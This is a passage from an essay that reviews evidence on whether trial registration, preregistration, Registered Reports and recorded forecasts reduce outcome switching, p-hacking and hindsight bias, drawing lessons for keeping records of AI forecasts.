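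Smaller comparisons are similarly inconclusive. Odutayo and colleagues mention two that favour registration. In an earlier study of cardiology trials by some of the same researchers, registered trials were less often positive. Another study found a trend towards larger treatment effects in trials registered late or not at all. But *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* reports no statistically significant difference in either of two comparisons of 169 acupuncture trials. The primary result was significant in 52.7% of registered trials and 55.9% of unregistered ones. In the second comparison, it was significant in 57.8% of trials registered in advance and 51.4% of all the others.

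Counting positive results is a crude way to look for manipulation, since a treatment may simply work. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) looked instead at how results are distributed around the 5% significance threshold. Without manipulation, about as many trials should barely pass as barely fail. Among drug trials that were not preregistered, they found a sudden jump in the number of results at the threshold, which suggests that some investigators or sponsors had pushed results past it or withheld those that fell short.

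The best case for registration concerns trials that are never published. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of the three such trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, the paper found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations over an average advantage of 0.35.

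Unpublished trials could explain most of the gap, which suggests that companies published their good results and withheld the poor ones. Differences in trial design did not seem to explain it, since Oostrom found that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar lengths, doses and patients. The gap was smaller after the journals' 2005 rule, and smaller among trials on ClinicalTrials.gov than among trials that were not preregistered. But Oostrom warns that norms about openness were changing at the same time. The registry also opened only in 2000, while her data go back to 1969, so comparing registered with unregistered trials partly means comparing recent trials with old ones.

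Odutayo and colleagues found no link between registration and positive results in industry-funded trials (the ratio was 1.03), which seems to suggest the opposite. But they looked only at published trials, so they missed any failures that companies left unpublished, and they compared trials of quite different treatments. The difference they found between industry-funded and other trials was also barely significant and did not hold in all their checks. Oostrom used the same standard measures of efficacy throughout, so her result is not evidence about outcome switching. Registration may have made it harder to leave a whole trial unpublished while doing little to stop investigators from switching outcomes in the trials they published.

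### How often investigators switch outcomes

Auditors have measured outcome switching by comparing articles with their registry entries. Jones and colleagues gathered 27 such audits, which covered a median of 65 trials. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The middle half of the audits found rates from 17% to 45%, partly because auditors used different definitions and examined different specialties. When Jones and colleagues kept only the audits that used outcomes registered in advance, the median rose to 41%. One reason may be that an entry written late in a trial is more likely to match the article, since its author may already know what the article will say. A low discrepancy rate can therefore be a sign of bad registration.

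Some investigators drop the registered outcome, demote it to a secondary outcome or replace it with a new one, while others keep the measure but change when they take it. In one audit of pain treatment trials, the timing differed from the registry entry in 38 of 79. Prieto and colleagues caution that a discrepancy does not by itself prove bias, because the investigators may have had a good reason for the change and made it before seeing any data. Eight of the audits examined whether the changes had helped to produce a statistically significant result, and in the median audit half of the changes had. The auditors often could not tell, however, because nobody had published the results for the abandoned outcome.

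Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, took a random sample of trials published between 2011 and 2015, not limited to any specialty or set of journals, and compared 559 articles with the registries. Four of the trials had no entry, 92 had registered only after the study was complete, and 74 had entries with a missing or unclear primary outcome. Of the remaining 389, 130 had changed the primary outcome. Only 259 of the 559, or 46%, had therefore registered a clear outcome before the study ended and then reported it unchanged. This standard is generous, because a trial could meet it by registering shortly before it ended.

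Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the changes mattered. They converted results to odds ratios, with lower numbers favouring the treatment. The ratios in trials with a changed outcome were on average 0.84 times those in the other trials, which they describe as a 16% larger effect. The difference remained when they adjusted for funding, design and risk of bias. It nearly vanished when they left out trials with more than two groups of patients; the figure became 0.96 and was no longer distinguishable from 1. Trials with many groups offer more comparisons to choose from, so switching outcomes may bias the results most in those trials. The average may also have depended on a few unusual trials.

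In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, one of two newer audits presented at the Peer Review Congress in 2025, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined 130 randomly chosen trials published in 2024. Investigators had registered 69 of them (53%) in advance. The paper cites an older estimate of 21% for trials published between 2005 and 2017, so advance registration seems to have become more common. But 24 of the 69 (35%) had at least one substantive discrepancy in the primary outcome, and only 37 of the 130 trials had both registered in advance and reported what they registered. Among the trials that registered late, the median delay was 632 days. Two articles gave a registration number that belonged to a different trial.

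In *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, Nelson, Tse and colleagues examined 434 articles from the second half of 2024 and found that 82.7% gave a registration number. They looked more closely at 100 of those and found that 23 trials had registered late and 18.5% of the primary outcomes in the articles disagreed with the registry entries. This is lower than the other figures, but those count trials rather than outcomes. Nelson and colleagues found little change over ten years.

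Journals have not always carried out their threat. Cristea and colleagues found that 24 of 60 trials without advance registration appeared in journals whose own instructions required it. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, studied 12 journals on digestive and liver disease and found that 14.5% of trials in the journals that required registration had none at all. An editor could have caught these in minutes by searching for a registration number. Comparing registered and reported outcomes takes much longer, so editors probably don't do it more reliably.

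### What editors did when someone else checked

In late 2015, a team at Oxford led by Ben Goldacre tested what would happen if outsiders compared trial reports with the trials' plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how they checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. For the plan, they used the trial's protocol if a version from before the trial began was public, and the registry entry otherwise. Whenever they found an undeclared departure from the plan, they wrote a short letter to the journal, within its deadline and word limit, and put their working online. In line with CONSORT, they treated declared changes as correct reporting.

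They checked 67 trials and found undeclared discrepancies in 58 (87%). That figure includes secondary outcomes, so it is not comparable with the audits above. The articles for 19% of the trials left out at least one primary outcome entirely. The articles reported just over half of the 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 undeclared new ones, an average of 5.4 per trial. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check.

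The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 20 it received and *JAMA* all 11. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* put both of its letters online, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* all five. Only one letter led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, but the editors of *The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they had never required authors to comply with it. They also said they lacked space for every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes published. They added that interested readers could compare the article with the registration and protocol. The editors of *Annals* published a critique of the project, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The editors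 of *JAMA* thought that errors in a registry were mainly the responsibility of the people who ran it.

The editors reasonably pointed out that plans can be poor and that registry entries can be vague or out of date. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol. But these problems are reasons to explain in the article any change to the planned outcomes, which is all CONSORT requires. The *Annals* editors said they preferred to rely on protocols, yet none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. When Goldacre's team asked for a protocol that one article had described as available on request, the drug company Gilead told them it was confidential.

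*The Lancet* generally printed the letters beside replies from the trials' authors, and its editors did not say who was right. According to Goldacre and colleagues, most of the authors misunderstood what they should have specified and when. Goldacre's team were a party to the dispute they were judging, but they published every coding sheet so that readers could check their judgments. They acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. They had also added two outcomes to their own study after starting it, which they disclosed in a few sentences of the article.

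They had meant to continue beyond the six weeks but gave up because of the workload and the rejections.

### A record that nobody has to check

Twenty years after journals began requiring registration, about a third of trials registered in advance still report a different primary outcome from the one they registered, and many others register too late for the entry to be good evidence of the original plan. It is unknown whether this switching was worse before the rule, because earlier trials left no public plans to compare with their articles. Registration may explain some of the fall in positive results among heart trials, but comparisons of trials from the same period suggest that its average effect on positive results is small and may be zero.

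The registries have nevertheless made it possible to detect outcome switching. Every audit described here relied on them, as did Goldacre's letters. Registry entries that nobody routinely reads seem to work best against misconduct that is easy to detect. One person searching a registry can find a trial that never reported its results, so a company that hides results risks being caught. But to find a switched outcome, someone has to spend an afternoon comparing the registry entry with the published paper, and then persuade an editor to take the discrepancy seriously.

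There is much less evidence about the effect of routine checking, because so few journals have tried it. The *BMJ* treats registry entries as its main source for planned outcomes, but it published only three trials during Goldacre's six weeks, and two of them needed correction letters. The evidence from medicine is therefore a reason not to rely on a date stamp alone for AI forecasts, but it is only weak evidence about how much an auditor would add.

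## Do preregistered psychology studies report different results?

Medical journals made registration a condition of publication, but in psychology it is mostly voluntary. Psychology preregistrations also tend to include more than a trial registry requires, usually some kind of analysis plan. If these plans limit what researchers can do with their data, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis. Some comparisons find a very large drop and others find none.

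A lower share of positive results in preregistered studies could have several causes. A plan may stop researchers from trying analyses until one works, as supporters hope. But researchers might also preregister mainly when they test ideas that are likely to fail, such as someone else's doubtful finding. People who preregister may be more careful than their colleagues and would report fewer flukes even without a plan. Some forms of preregistration also get failed studies published that would otherwise have gone unpublished, which lowers the published share of positive results even if no researcher behaves differently. Nobody has settled the matter by randomly assigning psychologists to preregister or not, so we have to weigh these explanations for each comparison.

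### Matched studies

The comparison by van den Akker and colleagues is the best test of ordinary preregistration because it left out Registered Reports. The researchers paired each of 193 published preregistered studies with an unregistered study that came out in the same year and shared some of its references. Each preregistered study had earned either a badge from a journal or a $1,000 prize from the Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework. On average, 69% of the results in a preregistered study were positive, compared with 68% in an unregistered one.

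*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, gives a 99% confidence interval for this difference. Converted to percentages, the share for preregistered studies could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 79%. That range is consistent with a moderate benefit, but not with a drop of fifty points. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29, against 0.36), though this could be due to chance.

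Preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116 in unregistered studies. The means were 959.6 and 536.6, but a few very large studies pulled both up. Preregistered studies were also more likely to have based their sample size on a power analysis (55% compared with 23%), which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Larger studies are more likely to detect real effects, so preregistration could have removed some false positives while bigger samples added true ones. But the two groups still looked the same when the researchers adjusted for sample size.

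The way the researchers counted results is a bigger worry. For preregistered studies, they looked up each hypothesis in the plan and took the first matching result in the article. Unregistered studies have no plan, so the researchers counted every test in the results section except technical checks and anything labelled exploratory. That includes many minor tests, which authors have less reason to polish. If the main hypotheses in those articles were supported much more than 68% of the time, the method may have hidden a real difference between the two groups.

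Authors do seem to benefit from preregistering. The preregistered articles averaged 18.3 citations, compared with 15.1 for the others. Their larger samples may explain the difference, but readers may also be giving authors credit for having a plan without reading it.

### Plans that leave choices open

Ordinary plans may make little difference because many leave important choices open. In *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues compared 300 preregistrations with the articles that followed. The plans often lacked details that someone else would need to run the study properly. Researchers were best at specifying how they would define and measure their variables, and at doing what they had specified. They departed from their plans mainly in how they collected data, which statistical model they used and whom they excluded, often without telling readers.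 Excluding a few participants or changing a model can move a result across the significance threshold, so plans especially need to settle these choices. Plans did not improve over the years studied, but researchers who used more comprehensive templates generally wrote more usable ones.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined a smaller group of studies in more depth. They took every article that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, which gave them 38 plans. They set aside four because they could not tell which document was the final plan, and seven because something basic was missing, usually the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article did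 not fully disclose. These departures concerned the analysis in 13 studies and the rules for excluding participants in 12.

Many departures were harmless. Several authors told Claesen and colleagues that they had not mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses because everyone does it. Other teams made real changes and handled them well. One excluded eight people under its registered rule, then four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. Its article disclosed this and said that keeping the four would not have altered the results. Claesen and colleagues did not assess whether the undisclosed changes mattered, and they say that a departure does not prove manipulation.

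Their audit also depended on judgment. An early version, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *A solution to psychology's reproducibility problem just failed its first test*, reported that all 27 studies had departed from their plans. After 19 of the articles' authors sent comments, the team changed 14 of its 162 assessments. The team also read vague plans leniently. If a plan listed "possible predictors" for a model, the team accepted any final model compatible with the list. Researchers can therefore do well in this kind of audit by writing vague plans.

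Researchers also change which hypotheses they report. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* examined 459 preregistrations, the pool the 193 matched studies came from. It found that 52% of studies left out at least one planned hypothesis, 57% added at least one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction.

The matched comparison counted only hypotheses whose results appeared in the articles, so failures omitted from the preregistered studies could explain part of its null result. If a team registers four hypotheses, two succeed, and the article omits one of the failures, the article reports two successes out of three, and the success rate appears to be 67% instead of 50%.

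### A retracted paper on rigour

A paper by leading advocates of preregistration made false claims about its own preregistration. In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper, a study by Protzko and colleagues of 16 new findings in social and behavioural science. Four laboratories had tested the findings and tried to replicate them, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. According to a news report relayed in *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, a mailing-list post, the paper put the replicability of these findings at 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some earlier analyses. The Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working* said the study showed that low replicability was not inevitable. The centre's director, Brian Nosek, led one of the four laboratories and is the first author of *The Preregistration Revolution*.

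The project had no comparison group of findings produced without these methods, so it gives only weak grounds for crediting them. Jessica (2023), in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, relays three ways in which the paper's definition of replicability differed from earlier ones, which makes the 86% hard to compare with other figures.

*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, a published critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, pointed out that the project's analyses of replicability had not been preregistered, although the article reporting them said they had. The project's original subject was the "decline effect", the idea that a finding may weaken simply because scientists investigate it.

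The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024) quotes the retraction notice, which cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Jessica, a computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation, also looked for the preregistered plans that the paper claimed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes the researchers as saying they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors". One of the critics rejected that explanation in a comment under Jessica's post, arguing that the paper had obscured the study's original purpose and played down inconvenient results.

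The retraction removes a well-publicised argument for preregistration, but it is not evidence that preregistration fails, because nobody had preregistered the central analyses. It also shows that peer review may not catch a false claim of preregistration. Jessica notes that two reviewers had complained before publication about missing details on the pilot studies. The critics could eventually make their case because the project's files were on the Open Science Framework, but reading them took outsiders a great deal of time.

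### Registered Reports

The strongest evidence that planning ahead changes results comes from Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

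Much of the conflict between the two studies concerns ordinary articles, which had positive results 96% of the time in Scheel and colleagues' study and 68% in van den Akker and colleagues' matched comparison. Scheel and colleagues looked at each article's first hypothesis, which is often the one the article was written to support, and counted partial support as a success. Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every test.

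Riskier hypotheses probably explain some of the gap. Researchers often use Registered Reports to repeat earlier studies, and an attempt to repeat a doubtful finding may well fail. But if all other Registered Reports had the 96% success rate of ordinary articles, more than half of Registered Reports would have to be replications to bring the average down to 44%, even if every replication failed.

Unpublished failures are also unlikely to account for the whole gap. If researchers writing ordinary articles also succeeded 44% of the time, 56 of every 100 studies would fail. Journals that published all 44 successes could publish only about two of the failures before the share of positive results fell below 96%. Some studies do go unpublished, but it is hard to believe that 54 of 56 failures do. More likely, researchers also turn some failures into successes by adjusting the analysis or the hypothesis.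 Scheel and colleagues say only that a reduction in publication bias, false positives or both is a plausible factor. Their comparison also can't rule out that the early users of Registered Reports were unusually careful.

*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) lists two other comparisons, both of which mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of unregistered ones, and Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. These smaller gaps would make sense if Registered Reports were responsible for most of the difference. However, Schäfer and Schwarz also found that effects were about as small in ordinary preregistered studies as in Registered Reports, which suggests that preregistering a plan can help even when a journal has not guaranteed publication. They drew their unregistered articles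 from across psychology without matching them by topic, so the preregistered studies may have covered subjects where effects are smaller.

### A registry that sends plans back

Wiseman and Watt's own study concerns parapsychology, or research on alleged psychic abilities such as extrasensory perception. The subject is useful here because we have a rough idea of what an unbiased literature would look like if nobody has psychic abilities: sound experiments tested at the 5% level should produce positive results about 5% of the time.

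The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a study registry since 2012. Researchers who register a confirmatory study have to state how they will test their hypotheses, when they will exclude data and what will count as adequate evidence. The registry's administrators review each plan, and they have asked for changes to almost every submission because something was missing or ambiguous. The accepted plan goes online, and researchers cannot change or withdraw it once testing has begun.

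Wiseman and Watt found 38 confirmatory studies with results on the registry. These studies tested 100 hypotheses, of which 16% succeeded. Wiseman and Watt compared them with unregistered studies published in the same nine journals over the same period, in which 46.6% of 204 hypotheses succeeded. At least one hypothesis succeeded in 33% of the registered experiments and 63% of the unregistered ones.

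Riskier hypotheses probably don't explain the difference here, because both groups of studies looked for psychic abilities and covered a similar mix of topics. Differences between the researchers are a likelier explanation, since sceptics may be more inclined to register. Publication also matters, because the unregistered group contained only studies that a journal had accepted, while researchers who registered could post a short report of a failed study on the registry without an editor's approval.

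Fifteen of the 53 confirmatory studies on the registry had no results to count. If these 15 tested as many hypotheses each as the others, success on every hypothesis would raise the registered share to about 40%, still below the unregistered share, and failure on every one would lower it to about 12%. Readers can make this calculation because the registry lists the missing studies, but nobody knows how many unregistered studies failed. One reason for caution is that Watt runs the registry, and she and Wiseman classified the results themselves.

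Even 16% is about three times the 5% that chance alone should produce. Wiseman and Watt mention that preregistration does not remove problems such as poor randomisation and sensory leakage, in which participants pick up the answer from ordinary clues. The rate was closer to 5% in a forerunner of Registered Reports that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran between 1976 and 1992. In its registered reports, 8.4% of the results were significant, compared with 28.4% in other reports.

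### Economists with and without a plan

In economics, the effect of a detailed plan can be studied separately from the effect of outside review. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information about a trial. Researchers may add a pre-analysis plan, and about half do, but nobody vets it. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without.

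Brodeur and colleagues looked for an excess of results just past the threshold for statistical significance, as Decker and Ottaviani did with drug trials. Such an excess is a sign of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant) or selective publication. They found no evidence that preregistration by itself reduced the excess, but it was smaller at the 5% threshold when researchers had also filed a pre-analysis plan. The excess also appeared smaller in trials whose registrations explicitly discussed sample size or statistical power.

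Some of the registrations without a visible effect were made after the trial had begun. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its entry appeared before the trial ended. Only 29 of the articles met the stricter standard of registering before the trial began. From January 2018 the American Economic Association's journals required registration for every field experiment submitted, but only 35% of the test results in those journals came from trials registered before they ended.

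The evidence for detailed plans is also limited. It comes from 44 articles whose authors chose to write a plan and may have been more careful to begin with. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, presumably because reluctant authors would write worse ones. The tests Brodeur and colleagues used miss any manipulation that pushes a result far beyond the significance threshold. They filed a plan for their own study but call the study exploratory, because they cannot prove that they wrote the plan before running any analyses.

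### Detail, review or guaranteed publication

The arrangements differ in what they demand of researchers, and in what happens to an unwelcome result.

| | Detailed plan | Outside review before results | Results appear even if negative | Compared with unregistered work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics trials, registration only | No | No | Not guaranteed | No difference found near the 5% threshold |
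| Economics trials with a pre-analysis plan | Varies, but more than bare registration | No | Not guaranteed | Smaller excess of results just past the 5% threshold |
| Psychology studies with a badge or prize | Varies | No | Not guaranteed | 69% positive, against 68% |
| Parapsychology registry | Yes | Yes | Usually, on the registry | 16% positive, against 46.6% |
| Registered Reports in psychology | Yes | Yes | Yes | 44% positive, against 96% |

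A dated entry alone seems to do little to change what researchers report. Some evidence from economics suggests that detailed plans help, even without outside review or a promise of publication. The psychology studies do not contradict this, since many of their plans were too vague to constrain researchers much.

The differences are largest where an outsider reads the plan before there are any results. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve a lot of scrutiny and transparency. They base this partly on comparing their registry with the psychology studies with badges, but the two come from different fields and used different counting methods. The effect of review is also hard to separate from the effect of having a detailed plan. If almost every plan sent to the parapsychology registry needed revision, its researchers were not writing complete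 plans on their own, and the reviewers may have helped mainly by making them fill the gaps.

Guaranteed publication would lower the share of positive results in journals even if reviewers never improved a plan. It may also change how researchers behave, since an author whose article is already accepted has less to gain from a significant result. Every Registered Report includes both guaranteed publication and advance review, so we cannot tell from the 44% figure how much each contributed. A journal could find out by reviewing every plan in advance and promising publication to a random half of the authors.

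Reviewing a study's plan beforehand does not ensure that anyone compares it with the finished article. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes how the psychologist Peter Clayson and his team examined research using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Of the 385 preregistered studies and Registered Reports they found, 92 had so far led to published papers, and only 15 of those fully followed their registered plans. Clayson thinks that researchers short of time do not bother to report small departures that seem unlikely to affect the result; he does not suspect fraud. He suggests that journals look for reviewers willing to check papers against their plans.

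## Does recording a prediction change the mind of the person who made it?

Registries help readers catch a researcher who departs from her plan. Supporters of preregistration often claim that writing the plan also stops her from deceiving herself. In *The Pros and Cons of Preregistration*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers compares preregistration to an inoculation against hindsight bias and motivated reasoning. Nosek and colleagues call it an effective solution to a mistake that hindsight bias makes hard to avoid. Rubin, by contrast, describes the usual case for preregistration in terms of its benefit to readers, who can compare a dated plan with what the researchers did.

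The audits of medical trials and psychology studies leave little doubt that outsiders can find discrepancies when they look. Whether authors correct themselves is a separate question, and the answer affects how AI forecasters should keep records. If writing a forecast down keeps its author honest, a private diary would provide much of the benefit. Otherwise, other people need access to the record, and someone has to read it.

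*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) discusses memory, reconstruction and motivation as sources of the bias, and a record might affect any of them. Writing a number down may help the forecaster remember it. Rereading it saves her from reconstructing it, and knowing others can read it may weaken her motive to flatter herself. Fischhoff had people's forecasts about Nixon's trips on file, but their memories of those forecasts still shifted, so it isn't enough for a record to exist. They could not reread the originals, though, so his study doesn't show what rereading would have done.

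### Poster presenters with and without a plan

Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, asked 351 researchers presenting posters at scientific conferences how expected their results seemed now that they knew them. If preregistration curbs hindsight bias, those who had preregistered should have found their results less expected, other things being equal. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the correlation between preregistering and expectedness was −0.01, practically zero. Blank and colleagues describe their study as the first empirical test of whether preregistration reduces hindsight bias, and say the result initially surprised them.

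With 351 people, a correlation of −0.01 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.09. If half the presenters had preregistered, a reduction in expectedness of up to about 0.2 standard deviations would fit that interval. If only a tenth had, the limit would be nearly 0.4, about as large as the 0.36 shift in people's memories of how confident they had been before a task.

The project page *Preregistration and hindsight bias* reports that preregistration was "unrelated to hindsight bias", which is a stronger claim than the correlation supports. A presenter who calls her result expected may be right, and to show that she is biased we would need to know what she expected beforehand. The presenters also chose whether to preregister. Suppose those who did were more confident of their hypotheses and would have rated their results 7 out of 10 for expectedness before seeing them, while the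 others would have said 6. If hindsight then added a point to the ratings of the unregistered group only, both groups would report 7, and the correlation would be zero even though preregistration had prevented the bias. If people instead mostly preregister tests of ideas they doubt, the correlation could make preregistration look more effective than it is.

Blank and colleagues suspect that preregistration had little hindsight bias to reduce, because psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. That is plausible for people who have spent months on a study and may remember well what they hoped to find. However, a rating of expectedness can miss a change in memory, since someone can call an outcome a surprise and still misremember her forecast of it. So the poster study gives some reason to doubt that preregistering makes results feel less expected afterwards, but it doesn't show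 whether the imagined mathematician would have remembered her 10% forecast any better for having filed it.

### Experts who defended failed forecasts

Even a forecaster who remembers her prediction correctly can refuse to learn from it. Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from foreign policy experts in the 1980s. The project led to an article in 1999 and the book *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that, for the book, Tetlock gave experts three possible outcomes for each event, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each one was. The project ran for almost 20 years, so Tetlock could compare many of their answers with what happened.

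*Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, summarises the 1999 article. In 1988, for example, Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. Overall, experts who said they were at least 80% certain of a prediction were right only 45% of the time. Someone who always says 80% and is right 45% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.37. She would do better by always saying 50%, which scores 0.25.

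Experts whose forecasts had gone badly stayed nearly as confident in their understanding of political causes as those whose forecasts had gone well. Tetlock catalogued their defences. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three from the 2005 book: the timing was off, it was a close call, or the expert had bad luck, such as an outside shock that nobody foresaw. Some experts in the 1999 article said they had been almost right because the coup against Gorbachev could have saved communism. Others said that prediction was more or less impossible, and Caplan wonders why they had then given such high probabilities.

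Any of these defences can be fair. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI agent would have run a small company for a year without human help, and no agent did.

| Her defence | What she might point to | When it would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| It nearly happened | An agent lasted eleven months | She also marks down her own narrow successes |
| Only the timing was off | An agent succeeds in spring 2028 | Her original forecast gave a good share of the remaining 20% to 2028 |
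| An outside shock intervened | A war cut off the supply of chips | She had made the forecast conditional on supply |
| It was bad luck | She had allowed a 20% chance of failure | About four in five of her other 80% forecasts come true |
| Nobody can predict AI | Expert forecasts disagree widely | She withdraws her other confident forecasts too |

Tetlock's experts often failed the test in the first row. They claimed to have been almost right when they were wrong, but very rarely conceded that they had been almost wrong when they were right. Suppose an expert gets 10 forecasts out of 20 right, and three of her successes and three of her failures were close calls. She can claim 13 out of 20 if she counts the close failures as successes, but her score stays at 10 if she also counts the close successes as failures.

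The timing defence will come up often with AI, because many disputes are about when something will happen rather than whether it will. People grading AI 2027, a published, dated scenario of rapid AI progress, have to decide how much credit to give a prediction when the event happens late.

A forecaster should lose some confidence in her theory when its prediction fails, even if the failure could be bad luck. According to CXO Advisory, the 2005 book judged experts against Bayesian updating, a rule for how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose the forecaster was 70% confident in a theory of fast progress and 30% confident in a rival theory of slower progress. Under the fast theory, the company-running agent had an 80% chance of arriving on time, and under the slow theory it had a 30% chance. The chance that the fast theory is right and the agent fails to arrive on time is 0.7 × 0.2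 = 0.14, while for the slow theory it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her confidence in the fast theory should therefore drop to 0.14 ÷ 0.35, or 40%, even though that theory allowed a one-in-five chance of failure.

Tetlock also asked experts how they would react if researchers announced a new discovery, and randomly varied which side of an argument it favoured. The experts were sceptical only when the discovery conflicted with their views. According to the publisher's summary of a later version of the article, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, biases such as overconfidence and clinging to old beliefs were stronger in experts who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

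Tetlock's work shows that a forecaster can have her prediction on file, see it fail and keep her view of the world almost intact. It doesn't prove that recording forecasts had no effect on the experts, because he had no comparison group whose forecasts went unrecorded, and experts in such a group might have been even more stubborn. The records were far more useful to Tetlock than to the experts, since he could not have calculated the 45% without them.

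Caplan thinks the experts would have been more modest if they had bet money on their forecasts. He bases this on a 2005 experiment in which Hoelzl and Rustichini gave people a vocabulary test and two ways to win $10, either by scoring in the top half or by taking a 50% chance regardless of their score. When the test changed from easy to unfamiliar, people went from overconfident to underconfident, but the change was significant only when the $10 was real. However, comparing one's vocabulary with other people's is quite different from forecasting the fall of a government. When Caplan imagined betting on his own conclusion, he lowered his confidence in it to 75%.

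### Giving a probability for every outcome

Recording a forecast may change the forecaster's mind while she is still writing it. One way to encourage this is to ask for a belief distribution, which divides 100% among all the possible outcomes. Instead of predicting a score of 65%, she might give an 8% chance to a score of 41–50%, 23% to 51–60%, 48% to 61–70%, and 21% to 71–80%. Having to consider outcomes she would otherwise ignore should make her less sure of her best guess.

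Earlier experiments by Haran and colleagues seemed to confirm this. They asked some people directly for a range they were 90% sure contained the answer, and calculated the equivalent range from other people's belief distributions. The ranges from the distributions were wider and more often contained the answer. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the method was partly responsible for this result. People who see a slider for each possible outcome may feel they should put some probability on every one, even outcomes they think are impossible, which would widen their range without making them less confident.

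Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments that measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants usually made a prediction and were then randomly assigned to give a belief distribution or not. Some experiments also included a group that gave a 90% interval. All participants then rated their confidence on a nine-point scale and estimated the chance that their prediction was correct or close enough.

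Hu and Simmons asked 583 American football fans to predict how many points teams would score. On average, the fans thought they had a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but they were that close only 37.7% of the time. Fans who gave a belief distribution were more overconfident than fans who gave only a prediction, rating their confidence 0.58 scale points higher and their chance of being close 4.3 percentage points higher. Each fan also received a 20-cent bonus and could bet it on the prediction, doubling it if the prediction was close and losing it if not. At the fans' actual success rate, betting would leave them with about 15 cents on average. Fans who gave a distribution were no less willing to bet. They may have been slightly more willing, but that difference could be due to chance.

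Perhaps the fans had used the distribution to justify a guess they had already made. In another experiment, 1,816 people estimated what share of survey respondents preferred, say, Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some gave a distribution before their best guess, some gave one after it, and some gave none. Both groups that gave a distribution thought their guesses were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be close than the group that gave none did, but their guesses were no more accurate.

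The effect did not appear every time. People who picked the winners of football games were about as confident after giving a distribution as after giving an interval, and there was no significant effect in either direction in an experiment with 1,213 people. Hu and Simmons tried several ways of making people who gave distributions less confident, but these either did nothing or backfired. They had expected to confirm the earlier research, and in most of the experiments that allowed the comparison, they found wider ranges from the distributions. But they conclude that giving a belief distribution usually increases overconfidence, apparently because assigning probabilities to outcomes reinforces what people already believe.

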